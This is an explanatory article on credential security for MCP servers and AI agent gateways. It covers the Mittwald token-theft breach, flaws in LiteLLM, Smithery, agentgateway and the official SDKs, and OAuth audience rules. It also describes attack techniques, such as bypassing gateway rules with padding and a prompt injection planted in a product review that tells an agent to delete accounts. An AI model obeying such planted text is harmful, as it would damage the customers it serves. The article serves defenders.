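An attacker stole many credentials at once at Mittwald, a German web hosting company, whereas nobody stole any in the GitLost test. Mittwald ran an MCP server that let customers' AI assistants manage their hosting accounts. In the fall of 2026, the attacker used a flaw in this server to read its users' session tokens and compromised 56 customer projects. A central server can keep credentials off hundreds of less secure machines, but a single flaw in it may then expose all those credentials.

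### From the first probe to the shutdown

Mittwald's customers are mainly web agencies, which use it to run their clients' websites. They manage these sites in a control panel called mStudio. Mittwald's public description of the MCP server lists 116 tools for doing this work through an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT.

David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, relays the timeline that Mittwald's managing director, Robert Meyer, published on November 7.

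| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 21 | The attacker first tests a flaw in the MCP server |
| From October 23 | The attacker behaves like an ordinary customer, opens test accounts and tries simple injection attacks |
| October 27 | The attacker opens another account and exploits the flaw five minutes later |
| November 4 | Mittwald notices unusual behavior, locks the attacker's first account and switches off the MCP server |
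| November 5 | Mittwald blocks projects with traces of the attacker and disables mStudio logins and SSH access |
| November 6 | Mittwald finishes examining 56 compromised projects, and repeated scans find no others |
| November 7 | Mittwald restores mStudio and SSH access |

The attacker therefore had access for eight days. Mittwald says the attacker disguised the preparations as normal use. The first test also took place on an evening when much of the industry was busy with PHP2Shell, a flaw in the programming language PHP.

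Customers' websites stayed online, except for those that Mittwald blocked. Cyberdine Systems, another hosting company, reports in its article *Mittwald gehackt* that some projects showed traces of someone having retrieved files, databases or mailboxes. Mittwald has found no sign that anyone published customer data.

A second attack followed on the night before November 12. KIberblick's *Mittwald* (2026) reports that this attack used a flaw in the company's own website. Mittwald took the site down, shut off mStudio and SSH again as a precaution, and restored them the next day. The company found no sign that internal systems had been accessed. The MCP server had been offline for a week by then, so this attack can't have come through it.

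Mittwald infers from the timing in its logs that the first attacker used AI tools. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, quotes Meyer saying that sometimes "only seconds passed" between steps that would take a person much longer. An ordinary script is just as fast. Martin asked Mittwald how it had distinguished AI tools from a script and got no immediate answer.

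Mittwald hasn't disclosed the flaw or said whether it was in the company's own code or in an open-source MCP library. It promised a detailed report for the week of November 9, but KIberblick was still waiting for it on November 13, and none seems to have appeared since.

On October 20, the day before the first probe, the MCP project disclosed five flaws in its official TypeScript kit for building servers and clients. Nobody has published evidence linking them to the Mittwald breach. According to KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026), one of the flaws could send one client's answers to another client, but a misdirected answer wouldn't normally contain a session token.

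### Why a session token was enough

When a user logs in, a service checks the password and any second factor, such as a code from a phone. It then issues a session token so that the user doesn't have to log in again for every action. After that it checks only the token, so a thief who has it needs neither the password nor the code. Mittwald began offering passkeys, a stronger form of login, on November 7. They are worth having, but they wouldn't have stopped this attack, because someone with a stolen token doesn't have to log in.

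The MCP server acted for its users, so it needed their rights. According to David's summary of Mittwald's FAQ, a stolen token gave access to every project its user could reach. An agency employee who looks after 30 clients' websites may have access to all 30 projects, even if the assistant only worked on one.

According to Mittwald's setup guide, users approve a list of scopes when they connect an assistant, and the default scopes only permit reading. But Mittwald told affected customers to look for SSH users they hadn't created, which suggests that at least some of the stolen tokens could make changes. It isn't clear why. The stolen session tokens may have been a different credential from the scoped access tokens in the guide, or users may have approved wider scopes. Each scope in the guide specifies a type of resource and an action, such as reading databases, but not a particular project.

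The guide says access tokens expire after about an hour, which is a common limit. The documentation for mytoken, a token service from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, gives a usual range of a few minutes to an hour.

An attacker can get around this limit in several ways. By Mittwald's description, the server's login component renews users' tokens itself and shares a session store with the MCP server. If that store holds refresh tokens, someone who can read it can get new access tokens whenever the old ones expire. Someone who can keep reading the store doesn't need the refresh tokens, because customers supply fresh access tokens each time they use the server. An hour is also long enough to add an SSH key to a project, and that key keeps working after the token expires. Mittwald tells everyone who used the server after October 27 to assume that the attacker compromised their account,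 which would fit any of these methods.

### One stolen key and one breached gateway

Suppose 500 people at web agencies use AI assistants, and each person can reach four projects that none of the others can. If each person keeps a key on their own laptop, a thief who breaks into one laptop gets access to four projects, but if a gateway holds everyone's tokens, breaking into it could give the thief access to all 2,000.

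The damage depends on the kind of token stolen. The table below assumes that 50 of the 500 users have a valid one-hour token at any given moment, that everyone uses the gateway at least once in eight days, and that the refresh tokens are stored elsewhere. A per-project token gives access to one of the user's four projects.

| Kind of token | Thief takes one key from a laptop | Thief copies the gateway's tokens once | Thief reads the gateway's tokens for eight days |
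|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived, all the user's projects | 4 projects until revoked | 2,000 projects until revoked | 2,000 projects until revoked |
| One hour, all the user's projects | 4 projects for up to an hour | 200 projects for up to an hour | 2,000 projects, for up to an hour per token |
| Long-lived, one project | 1 project until revoked | 500 projects until revoked | 500 projects until revoked |
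| One hour, one project | 1 project for up to an hour | 50 projects for up to an hour | 500 projects, for up to an hour per token |

Short token lifetimes help a great deal against a thief who gets in once, but much less against one who stays. Per-project tokens help equally in both cases. If the refresh tokens are kept in the same store as the access tokens, a thief can use them to get new access tokens, so the rows for one-hour tokens become the same as those for long-lived tokens.

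The gateway can still be a reasonable choice despite these risks. Suppose each laptop has a 1% chance of losing its long-lived key in a given year. The 500 laptops would then lose an average of five keys a year, exposing 20 projects. If the gateway also has a 1% chance of a breach each year, its average loss is 1% of 2,000 projects, which is also 20. The laptops would expose a few projects in most years, while the gateway would expose none in most years but all 2,000 in a breach.

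So the gateway reduces the average loss only if it is harder to break into than a typical laptop. It probably is, if specialists run it and install fixes promptly. But a successful attack on it also yields 500 times as much, so attackers will put more effort into it. A company could run ten gateways with 50 users each, which would have the same average loss but limit a single breach to 200 projects. That limit holds only if the attacker can't use the same flaw on all ten.

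The laptops also still hold credentials, because each assistant needs one to reach the gateway. Umbraco, which makes software for managing websites, gives the assistant a substitute token that works only with Umbraco's MCP server and only for the tools the user has approved, so it is much less useful to a thief than the real token.

### Flaws in LiteLLM and an MCP hosting service

The Mittwald attacker copied tokens and used them, but a flaw in LiteLLM, BerriAI's gateway for language models and MCP tools, let attackers use a company's tools without obtaining a valid token. Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in CISA's KEV Catalog* (2026) describes the flaw, CVE-2026-59822. LiteLLM checked the key sent with each request. If the check failed, a fallback for another type of login filled in an empty login record and let the request continue, so any made-up token worked.

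On September 2, 2026, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalog of flaws that attackers are known to exploit and set a September 16 deadline for fixing it. BerriAI had a fix in version 1.84.0. Digital Matters reports that, according to BerriAI's advisory, an outsider could list and call every configured MCP tool and reach the services behind them. The documented impact doesn't include theft of the keys for language models.

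This makes it nearly the opposite of the Mittwald case. The attacker can't take anything to use elsewhere, and loses access when the company installs the fix. But replacing the tools' credentials wouldn't help, because the gateway would attach the new ones to the attacker's requests too.

LiteLLM also had a flaw of the other type, CVE-2026-42208, which CISA listed in May 2026. It let an attacker read the gateway's database and so get at the credentials LiteLLM manages. Attackers are evidently looking for such openings. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Wiz, a cloud security company, set up decoy servers and recorded real attacks on LiteLLM and MCP servers, including some that stole credentials.

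A flaw found in 2025 in Smithery.ai, which hosts MCP servers for other developers, could have reached much further. A developer supplies a code repository, and Smithery builds a container from it and runs it. *From Path Traversal to Supply Chain Compromise*, Ferry's report for GitGuardian, explains that a setting in the repository determined which folder Smithery built from, and that Smithery didn't properly restrict it. An attacker could point the setting at files on Smithery's build machine and get copies of them.

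One of those files held an administrator's credential that had far more rights than it needed and gave access to more than 3,000 hosted servers. An attacker could have used it to run code on those servers and intercept the API keys that their users sent. Smithery fixed the flaw quickly after GitGuardian reported it.

Per-project tokens would have helped less here than in the cases in the table above. They limit what each token gives access to, but an attacker who can run code on 3,000 servers can collect tokens from all of them. Restricting the administrator's credential was more urgent.

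The company Chainstack had a similar problem in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* reports that an MCP server in Chainstack's test environment required no login but had administrator rights over a whole cluster of machines. The attacker used it to reach parts of the live system and query a customer database. The server may have had no login because people don't expect a test server to hold a company's most powerful credentials.

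### Rules that a gateway applies to the wrong request

A gateway that checks every request can still let a forbidden one through if the request it forwards differs from the one it checked. *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* (Guan, 2026) describes two errors of this kind in agentgateway, an open-source gateway.

One involved long requests. Operators can write a rule that blocks any request containing certain text. To save memory, agentgateway kept only the beginning of a long request for inspection, but it forwarded the whole request. Guan put the forbidden text after a long stretch of padding, so the rule was applied only to the padding and the forbidden text reached the server behind the gateway.

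The other flaw involved sessions. Guan set a rule denying everything on a route to a sensitive server and a rule allowing everything on a route to an ordinary server. A client could start a session on the sensitive route and then present that session's ID on the ordinary one. Agentgateway applied the ordinary route's rule but sent the tool call over the existing connection to the sensitive server. The project rated this flaw 8.1 out of 10.

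Version 1.4.0 fixes both problems by recording which server each session belongs to and no longer presenting part of a request as the whole. The July 2026 version of MCP has no protocol sessions, so companies that move to it avoid the session problem. A gateway for that version can still misread a long request.

These errors matter more in a gateway that holds credentials for many services. In Guan's session test, the client never had a credential for the sensitive server and didn't need one. This is the same weakness as in LiteLLM, though much harder to find.

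### What the remedies cost

A gateway can store a reference to each token and fetch the token itself from a separate vault only when a call needs it. Someone who copies the gateway's database then gets only references, which are useless elsewhere. Corvic's proxy applies the same idea one step earlier by adding the key after a request leaves the sandbox. Storing references would help against a database flaw like LiteLLM's, but less against an attacker who controls the running gateway and can request tokens from the vault as the gateway does. The vault can still limit the rate of requests and raise an alarm if someone requests 500 tokens in a minute. Mittwald hasn't described its flaw, so outsiders can't tell which kind it was or whether references would have helped.

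The drawback is another service that has to work before any tool can, and that attackers can target. The long-lived credential also has to be stored somewhere. Umbraco's server keeps each user's stored entry for 30 days even though the access token lasts about an hour, presumably so that it can renew the token.

Short token lifetimes have the same problem. According to Mittwald's *OAuth Consent and Refresh Behavior*, tokens should renew in the background, and frequent requests to log in again are a sign of a bug, as most users would agree. A company could keep the refresh token only on the user's machine, so that a breached gateway couldn't renew access. But then an agent working overnight would stop about an hour after the user closed the laptop. In its setup guide, Mittwald instead offers long-lived API tokens for automated jobs, which the owner has to replace by hand.

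Separating customers should prevent a flaw that one customer triggers from exposing another's tokens. The strictest way is to run a separate copy of the server for each customer, which uses more memory and slows updates. Another way, which needs fewer resources, is to encrypt each user's token with a key that only that user's assistant sends. A thief who copied the stored tokens couldn't read them, but one who watched the running server could still take tokens as people used them. The server also couldn't work for a user who was offline.

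Shared servers are also easy to get wrong. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-45707* describes an MCP server for n8n that could serve many customers, each of whom sent their own address and key with every request. If a customer left out either one, the server silently used the operator's credentials and ran the request on the operator's system.

The n8n server and LiteLLM both continued when they should have stopped, as did an MCP server from the online-shop software company commercetools. When a request arrived without a token, that server used its own. commercetools (2026) changed the server in June to refuse such requests, and warned that this would break any remote client that relied on the old behavior. Stricter checks usually cause this kind of disruption, which is probably why such fallbacks exist. A strict gateway also stops everyone's work whenever the service that checks logins is down.

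In agentgateway, a rule that can't see the whole of a long request now fails with an error. If it is a "deny" rule, the error doesn't block the request. Guan therefore repeats the documentation's advice to write such rules so that a request gets through only if a check succeeds.

A central server makes it easier to revoke credentials quickly. Mittwald could cancel every token at once and block API keys as a precaution, without having to find 500 people and ask each of them to do it. But the response left all its customers, including those who had never used the MCP server, unable to log in to mStudio or use SSH for about two days.

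Users also have to revoke access in the right place. Mittwald's setup guide says that removing the server from their AI tool revokes access immediately. Doing so removes the tool's copy of the token, but a copy on the server or in a thief's hands could keep working until it expires or Mittwald cancels it. The server's public description tells users to revoke access in mStudio, which is better advice. On some services, even this takes effect slowly, because they check only a token's signature and expiry time. To notice a canceled token, they would have to look it up on every request.

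Mittwald revoked the tokens eight days after the attacker got in, but this couldn't undo what the attacker had already done with them. Customers who had used the server had to check every project for unfamiliar API keys, project tokens and SSH keys, any of which could let the attacker back in. They also had to replace the passwords stored in those projects for databases, mail accounts and outside services. An agency with 30 clients would have had to do this for each client and explain why.

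## Model Context Protocol: rules on which service may accept a token

At Mittwald, a stolen token worked for every project its user could reach. The MCP project tries to limit such thefts by tying each access token to one service. Under its rules, an MCP server must reject tokens meant for other services and must not forward the tokens it receives. The ban on forwarding goes back to at least June 2025. But the official software kits for building MCP programs had serious gaps until the fall of 2026, and some of the fixes take effect only after the developer changes a setting.

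### Two logins in one tool call

Suppose Alice, who works in finance, asks an agent which invoices are unpaid. The agent calls a tool on her company's MCP server, which gets the answer from an accounting service. This takes two logins. The client, the program that makes the agent's calls, has to show the MCP server that it may act for Alice. The MCP server then has to show the accounting service that it may read the invoices.

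The protocol's detailed rules cover the login to the MCP server. If the MCP server uses OAuth to log in to the accounting service, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a separate token from that service's own authorization server. The MCP server may instead use one password that opens a whole database.

Even the login at the MCP server is optional. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, cites a scan by the company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet in April 2026. The figure doesn't show how many of them required a login.

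### Why an MCP server may not pass the token on

The Model Context Protocol project forbids token passthrough, and already did in its *Security Best Practices* (2025). With token passthrough, Alice's client would get a token for the accounting service and send it to the MCP server, which would attach the same token to its own request instead of using a separate one. This would be the easiest way to build the server. It needs very little code, the server doesn't have to store any tokens, and the accounting service applies Alice's own permissions.

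One reason is that passthrough makes the MCP server's limits easy to avoid. Suppose the server allows each user 100 lookups an hour and blocks bulk exports. With passthrough, Alice's client has a token that the accounting service accepts, so the client, or anyone who copies the token, can call that service directly, where neither limit applies.

Passthrough also makes the logs less reliable. The current version of Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that an MCP server may be unable to read a token that another service issued, so it can't tell which client is calling. The accounting service's log may show the request as coming from Alice's client when the MCP server sent it. Neither log would then show the request's whole path to someone investigating a leak.

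A token that several services accept is also more useful to a thief. If the MCP server doesn't check which service a token was issued for, someone who breaks into an unrelated service can collect the tokens Alice used there and present them to the MCP server. If the MCP server then forwards them, the accounting service may trust the requests because they come from the MCP server, which is known as the confused deputy problem.

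The project also argues that a server that only forwards requests today may need its own controls later, and that separate tokens make these easier to add. That is true, but a developer could reasonably put off using separate tokens until then. The loss of limits is a better reason for the ban because it applies from the start.

### How a client gets a token for one server

Under the authorization rules of Model Context Protocol, the login at the MCP server works roughly as follows.

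1. The client calls the MCP server without a token. The server refuses and gives the address of a document about its login, and ideally the scope that the call needs.
2. The client reads the document, which names the authorization server that the MCP server trusts. It looks up that authorization server's login addresses and records its name.
3. The client opens the login page in Alice's browser. Its request contains the MCP server's address, in a field called "resource", and a scrambled form of a secret that the client has just made up.
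4. Alice logs in and approves. The authorization server sends her browser back to the client with a one-time code, and ideally with its own name.
5. The client compares that name with the one it recorded. It then sends the code, the original secret and the MCP server's address to the authorization server, and receives an access token.
6. The client sends this token with every request to the MCP server.

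The made-up secret is part of a method called PKCE. Someone who intercepts only the code can't exchange it for a token, because the authorization server also requires the secret.

Alice's token might contain the fields below. Some authorization servers instead issue a random string, and the MCP server looks up the same information.

| Field | Sample value | What the MCP server checks |
|---|---|---|
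| Issuer | login.example.com | Whether it trusts this authorization server |
| User | alice@example.com | Whose invoices it may return |
| Audience | mcp.example.com/invoices | Whether this is its own address |
| Scope | invoices:read | Whether the requested tool only reads |
| Expiry | 10:05, five minutes after issue | Whether the time has passed |

If someone steals this token and presents it to the company's payroll MCP server, the server should reject it because the token's audience is wrong.

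That depends on the authorization server putting a precise audience in the token. Clients must always send the "resource" field, but not every authorization server supports it. Without that support, the MCP server must find another way to confirm that the token is meant for it, or reject the token. Rejecting it would lock out every user, so some developers are probably tempted to accept it unconfirmed.

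Software that fills in the audience can still make it too general. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44428* (2026), the MCP project's registry, a public list of servers, used the audience "mcp-registry" for every copy, so a token meant for one copy also worked at another. The flaw was rated low severity, at 2.1 out of 10. GCVE's *GHSA-5H2M-4Q8J-PQPJ* (2026) describes a similar mistake in FastMCP, a separate kit for building servers. FastMCP ignored the server the client had named and issued the token for a general address from its own settings, so servers that shared the address could accept one another's tokens.

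The token's scope can also be too broad. If the MCP server's refusal doesn't name a scope, the client requests every scope the server lists. The protocol's stated reasons are that a general-purpose client can't know which scopes it needs and that the user can decide on the approval page. But Alice probably can't judge a list of 20 scopes either, so the token's breadth depends on the server's developer. The project advises developers to list only a few low-risk scopes and ask for others when a tool needs them. Clients should keep the scopes they already have when they request more, so a long task tends to end with a broader token than it started with.

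### Exchanging a broad token for a narrow one

Many companies put one gateway in front of several MCP servers so that employees log in once. The gateway needs a suitable token for each server. The RFC 8693 standard describes token exchange, in which a program gives an authorization server one token and gets back another, usually with fewer rights.

Red Hat, a software company, published a working example in December 2025. Its user, also called Alice, has a token whose audience covers three MCP servers, which handle code review, GitHub and weather forecasts. Keycloak, an open-source login system, is the authorization server.

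1. Alice's agent calls a code review tool through the gateway.
2. The gateway sends her token to Keycloak and names the code review server as the new audience.
3. Keycloak returns a token that still identifies Alice but is valid only for the code review server.
4. The gateway checks the new token's audience and whether Alice may use this tool.
5. The gateway replaces the original token in the request with the new one and forwards it.

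If the code review server turns out to be malicious, the other two servers will reject its token. Under passthrough, it would have had access to all three.

The GitHub and weather servers in the example don't use OAuth. The gateway fetches a key for each from a vault indexed by user and server. As with Anthropic's vault, these keys keep all their permissions.

Red Hat's published settings also include a risky fallback to Alice's original token if the exchange returns nothing. Forwarding that token would be passthrough, but a later check prevents this by rejecting any token whose audience isn't exactly the one server, and Alice's covers three. A company that copied the settings without this check would forward broad tokens whenever the exchange failed. The settings check the issuer of incoming tokens but not the audience, so a company should probably add an audience check there too.

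Token exchange limits what a malicious server can do with a token, but it does little to stop a hijacked agent, which can still call all three servers through the gateway. The gateway also has credentials for requesting exchanges and reading the vault, so a break-in there could be as serious as the one at Mittwald.

### A shared account or each user's own access

The MCP server in front of the accounting service could log in to it with either one shared service account or a separate token for each employee.

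| | Shared service account | A token for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The account needs enough rights for everyone's work, and the MCP server has to work out what Alice may see | The accounting service applies Alice's own rights |
| Logs at the accounting service | Every call comes from the same account | Each call shows Alice's name |
| Alice leaves the company | The company blocks her at the MCP server, and changes the key if she could have copied it | The company disables her account and cancels her tokens |
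| Someone hijacks Alice's agent | The agent may reach everyone's data if the MCP server's checks fail | The agent reaches only what Alice can |

A shared account is easier to set up, and sometimes it is the only choice. The shop's customers don't have accounts in its database, so the support agent has to use a shared one, and the gateway filters by customer number. A nightly job that runs without a user also needs its own account. Separate tokens are usually better for employees who already have accounts at the service, because they make a bug in the MCP server less likely to show one employee's data to another.

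But an agent acting as Alice can still have far too much access. If she is the finance director, she can approve payments, which an agent that answers questions about invoices doesn't need to do. The token should therefore have a narrow scope as well as identify her. Using separate tokens also means storing more credentials.

Either way, the company can easily mishandle Alice's departure. In a normal MCP setup, it has to revoke her access at each service separately, according to Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*. Disabling her company login may not cancel a refresh token that an MCP server has stored for the accounting service, and nobody would notice a problem until something used that token.

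### Company-managed consent and agent identity

Enterprise-Managed Authorization is an optional addition to MCP that lets a company decide which MCP servers its employees' agents may use. The decision moves to the company's identity provider, the system employees use to log in. The addition became stable on June 18, 2026, according to mcp.directory's *MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Explained (2026)* (2026).

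Alice logs in through the company's identity provider as usual. When her agent needs the invoice server, the client asks the identity provider for a grant, a short signed statement that Alice may use this server through this client. If company policy forbids this access, the provider issues no grant. Otherwise the client presents the grant to the MCP server's authorization server, which checks it and issues an ordinary access token without showing Alice an approval page.

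In the example code in Model Context Protocol's *Identity assertion*, both the grant and the access token last five minutes, and the authorization server accepts each grant only once. There is no refresh token, so the client needs a new grant from the identity provider each time the access token expires. If the company disables Alice's account just after issuing a grant, her agent loses access to the MCP server within about ten minutes. This limit does not apply to any token that the MCP server has stored for the accounting service.

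The Agentic AI Foundation argues that asking each user for consent is "the wrong model" for companies. Employees often can't judge such requests, and hundreds of individual approvals are hard to track. But one administrator's decision can now connect a server for every employee. Alice's agent might get one tool that reads mail from strangers and another that reads private files, although nobody chose that combination.

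The grant comes from *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), a proposed internet standard that is still a draft. That version dates from March 2, and the documentation for the attesto-phoenix software library, *Identity Assertion grant (ID-JAG / MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization)*, already cites revision 06. Companies that adopt the grant now should expect some changes.

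The grant also identifies the client, so a log can record that Alice acted through "finance-agent". In ordinary logins, clients increasingly identify themselves with a web address. The authorization server downloads a document from that address, which lists the client's name and the places where it may receive login codes. This proves that the client's publisher controls the website, but not which program is running on Alice's laptop. A malicious program on the laptop can give a genuine client's address, so that Alice sees the genuine client's name and approves, and the malicious program receives the code. Model Context Protocol requires authorization servers to display where the code will go and advises extra warnings when the destination is the user's own computer, but many people would probably click through them.

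Neither method identifies a particular agent. If Alice runs two agents in the same program and someone hijacks one, the logs may show the same user and client for both.

### What the July 2026 specification changed

The largest change in the July 28, 2026 version was the removal of sessions. Previously, a server could give the client a session ID at the start and require it with every later request. A company running several copies of a server then had to send each client back to the same copy or have all copies share a session store. Now each request contains everything the server needs, so any copy can answer it.

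A server may still need to keep data between calls, such as an invoice that Alice's agent is drafting. It can create a handle, an identifier for that draft, and return it to the model, which includes it in later tool calls. According to the Model Context Protocol release post, this works better than hidden session data because the model can see the handle and pass it from one tool to another.

The authorization changes were smaller, and the official list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026) puts most of them under "minor changes". One is the comparison of names in step 5 of the login. It prevents a mix-up attack, in which someone who controls one authorization server gets the client to send it a code from another. An agent's client may deal with dozens of authorization servers, so this attack is a bigger risk for MCP clients than for most programs. The protection is incomplete because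 authorization servers are only advised to send their names. If a server doesn't send its name, and hasn't announced that it will, the client continues without the check. The project plans to make the name compulsory in a later version.

Clients must also store their own login credentials separately for each authorization server and never reuse them at another. The project now discourages dynamic registration, which lets an unknown client sign itself up with an authorization server, but still supports it for compatibility.

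Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six such refinements and notes that companies have used the same methods with OAuth for years. But the rules for MCP have changed often, and Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have kept up.

The new version of the protocol requires OAuth 2.1 for the authorization servers that MCP servers use, but an MCP server can still operate without authorization. Some reports overstate the change, including SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026), which summarizes a report by the internet company Akamai and describes the new version as making OAuth 2.1 mandatory.

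### Whether the new version leaves more to developers

Kale argues that the July version moves enforcement "from the protocol to your endpoints and developers", and Akamai makes a similar criticism. Both are partly right, but the old sessions offered less protection than their criticism suggests.

In the official Python SDK, a server matched each request to a session by the session ID alone. Anyone who learned or guessed an ID could send messages in another user's session, whatever token they used (OSV, *PYSEC-2026-3482*, 2026).

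Handles can fail in the same way. Model Context Protocol forbids servers to accept a handle as proof of identity, so a handle that an attacker obtains through prompt injection is "a valid credential", as Kale describes it, only if the server breaks this rule. The protocol also recommends that servers store each handle with the user's ID from the access token. If another employee then presents the handle for Alice's draft invoice, the server finds that it belongs to Alice and refuses.

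The criticism is stronger on two other points. First, the maintainers of the Python kit could fix the session check once, and every server got the fix by updating, but a handle is part of a developer's own tool, so each developer has to write the check. Second, handles are in the model's context, where planted text can affect them, whereas the model didn't normally see the part of the request that contained the session ID. Even a server that checks ownership can't detect when planted text makes Alice's agent use the handle of another of her drafts.

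The project's preview of the new version contains another example of work that now falls to developers. A server asks the user "Delete 3 files?" and gives the client an encoded note to send back with the answer (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The note contains a step number and the file names a, b and c, but no signature. If the server trusts whatever comes back, a faulty or malicious client can show the user those three files and then return a note that lists others. The developer could prevent this by signing the note, but first has to realize that the client can change it.

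Akamai also warns about requests whose headers and bodies don't match. A gateway may approve a request because its header names a tool for reading invoices, while the body calls a tool for deleting them. Servers are supposed to reject such requests. If a server doesn't, the forbidden call gets through, much as in the errors Guan found in agentgateway.

### Flaws in the official kits

The protocol makes two basic assumptions, that a client sends its login data only to the right authorization server and that a server accepts only tokens issued for it. Most developers take their login code from one of the project's official kits instead of writing it themselves. In September and October 2026, the maintainers disclosed flaws in the Python and TypeScript kits that broke both assumptions.

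The Python flaw affected clients, which have to ask the MCP server where to log in. The SDK didn't always check the answer. According to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026), a malicious server could make the client send its long-lived client secret, the login code and the PKCE secret to the attacker, who could then exchange them for a valid token at the real service. Alice wouldn't notice, because the page she approved was genuine. For clients that log in without a person, the attack didn't require anyone's approval.

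The new comparison of names wouldn't necessarily have stopped this. A malicious MCP server could supply login details that named the real authorization server but gave the attacker's address for the final step. The client would record the real name, receive a code with the same name, and send everything to the attacker because the names matched. According to Model Context Protocol, the comparison is useless if the recorded name comes from an unchecked source. The kit's code for company-managed consent avoids the problem because the developer has to enter the authorization server's name in advance, so the client never gets it from the MCP server.

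The maintainers fixed the flaw in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0. But for clients that log in without a person, they warn in their notice that "upgrading changes nothing" until the developer also names the authorization server. Version 1.30.0 issues a warning about this, but Python hides that type of warning by default, so developers could easily install the fix without knowing that it isn't active.

The TypeScript flaw affected servers. If a company's authorization server issued tokens for several services, a server built with the kit accepted a valid token for any of them, which audience checks are meant to prevent. KIberblick reports that the maintainers added a check in October but left it off by default, presumably because many existing tokens would fail it. To use it, a developer must tell the kit which audience to expect and change the server's own code to report each token's audience.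 If the developer does only the first, the server rejects every request.

Both kits also mishandled redirects, a path Corvic's researchers had listed but not tested. If an MCP server redirected a client to another website, the client sent that site any API key the developer had put in a custom header, as GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* describes for Python. The TypeScript kit's client could also send refresh tokens and client secrets. For that kit, the update alone fixes the problem.

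Another flaw in the TypeScript kit sent one client's answers to another, and correct tokens wouldn't have prevented it. It occurred when a developer created one server object and used it for all clients. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) describes the flaw in the kit's older line, where the maintainers fixed it in February. The flaw was back in the newer line until October, and KIberblick found that the official examples had taught developers the unsafe pattern. Servers that use this pattern stop working after the update until someone rewrites them.

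Some servers are also vulnerable because they don't fit the arrangement the protocol assumes. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* explains that most MCP servers are wrappers around an existing service. The service treats the wrapper as a single client, however many programs use it. After Alice approves the wrapper once, the service may store a cookie in her browser and skip the approval page next time. An attacker can register a program with the wrapper and send Alice a login link. If she clicks it, the service recognizes the cookie and skips the approval page, and the wrapper sends the login code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token in Alice's name. The audience check doesn't prevent this, because the token is meant for that MCP server. To prevent the attack, the wrapper has to show its own approval page for each new program, with the program's name and the address that will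 receive the code.

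## Personal records: sorting tools by the data they reach

An access token's audience and scope limit where it works and what it permits, but they don't show how much harm exposing the data could do. The scopes "products:read" and "customers:read" look much alike. A stranger who uses the first does the shop no harm, because its products are already on its website, but one who uses the second may leave the shop with three days to report the breach to a regulator. It makes sense to sort an agent's tools by the data they reach and keep the strictest controls for the few that reach personal records.

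### Harmless data and regulated records

Harmless data is data that anyone may see, such as product descriptions and opening hours. A regulated record is one that the law or binding industry rules protect, such as a health record, a card number or personal data. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, defines personal data broadly, as any information about a person who could be identified, directly or indirectly. An order number counts, because the shop can look up who placed the order. Source code and supplier prices often fit neither description, but a company may want to guard them as closely as regulated records even if no privacy law requires it.

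A tool that reads only harmless data can run under looser rules because a leak does no damage. If a key opens only the catalog, the developer can leave it in the sandbox, let any script use it and log every result in full, which makes bugs easier to find. Looser rules also save the time that approvals take. A person who approves 50 catalog lookups in a morning will probably be less careful with the one request that matters.

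Data that isn't secret can still contain planted instructions. Suppose the catalog includes customer reviews, and someone writes in a kettle review that the agent should delete the account of whoever is asking. The catalog tool reveals nothing secret when it returns this review, but it adds the instruction to the context of an agent that may also have a tool for deleting accounts. Loose rules for the catalog are safe only if the agent's other tools are secure against any text the catalog tool returns.

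*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), includes a test called the Rule of 2. An agent may process text from uncontrolled sources, access sensitive information or act automatically, but it shouldn't do all three without human supervision. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, except that it covers any automatic action, including a change to the agent's own memory.

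AEPD's example of a forbidden setup is an agent that answers email automatically, and the shop's support agent does almost the same thing in a chat window. The shop has a good defense for order lookups, because its gateway returns only the logged-in customer's own orders and the agent therefore can't reach anything that it would be wrong to tell that customer. That defense doesn't work for deleting accounts, because the planted review would harm the logged-in customer.

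### How a read-only tool can cause a reportable breach

Read-only access, which developers often treat as the safe setting, prevents an agent from changing or deleting data but not from exposing sensitive data. An agent that reads out a list of customers' addresses can do serious harm without changing the database, while one that adds a kettle to a customer's basket has written to the database with almost no risk.

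Under the GDPR, a personal data breach includes unauthorized disclosure of or access to personal data, as well as its loss or alteration. If the agent tells another customer where the buyer of order 4418 lives, the shop has had a breach, even if the agent's database account is read-only. According to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*, a company must generally notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning about a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The shop might not have to report showing one address to one stranger, unless the buyer is hiding from a violent former partner. If the agent gave out 4,000 addresses, the shop would almost certainly have to report it.

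Under a European Commission proposal, companies would have to report only the riskier breaches and would have 96 hours to do so, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* explains. The proposal was still with a parliamentary committee in the summer of 2026.

### What the law requires of access

Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation limits personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, a principle known as data minimization, and requires appropriate security. Article 25 makes minimization the default for how much data a company collects, how extensively it processes the data, how long it stores the data and who can access it.

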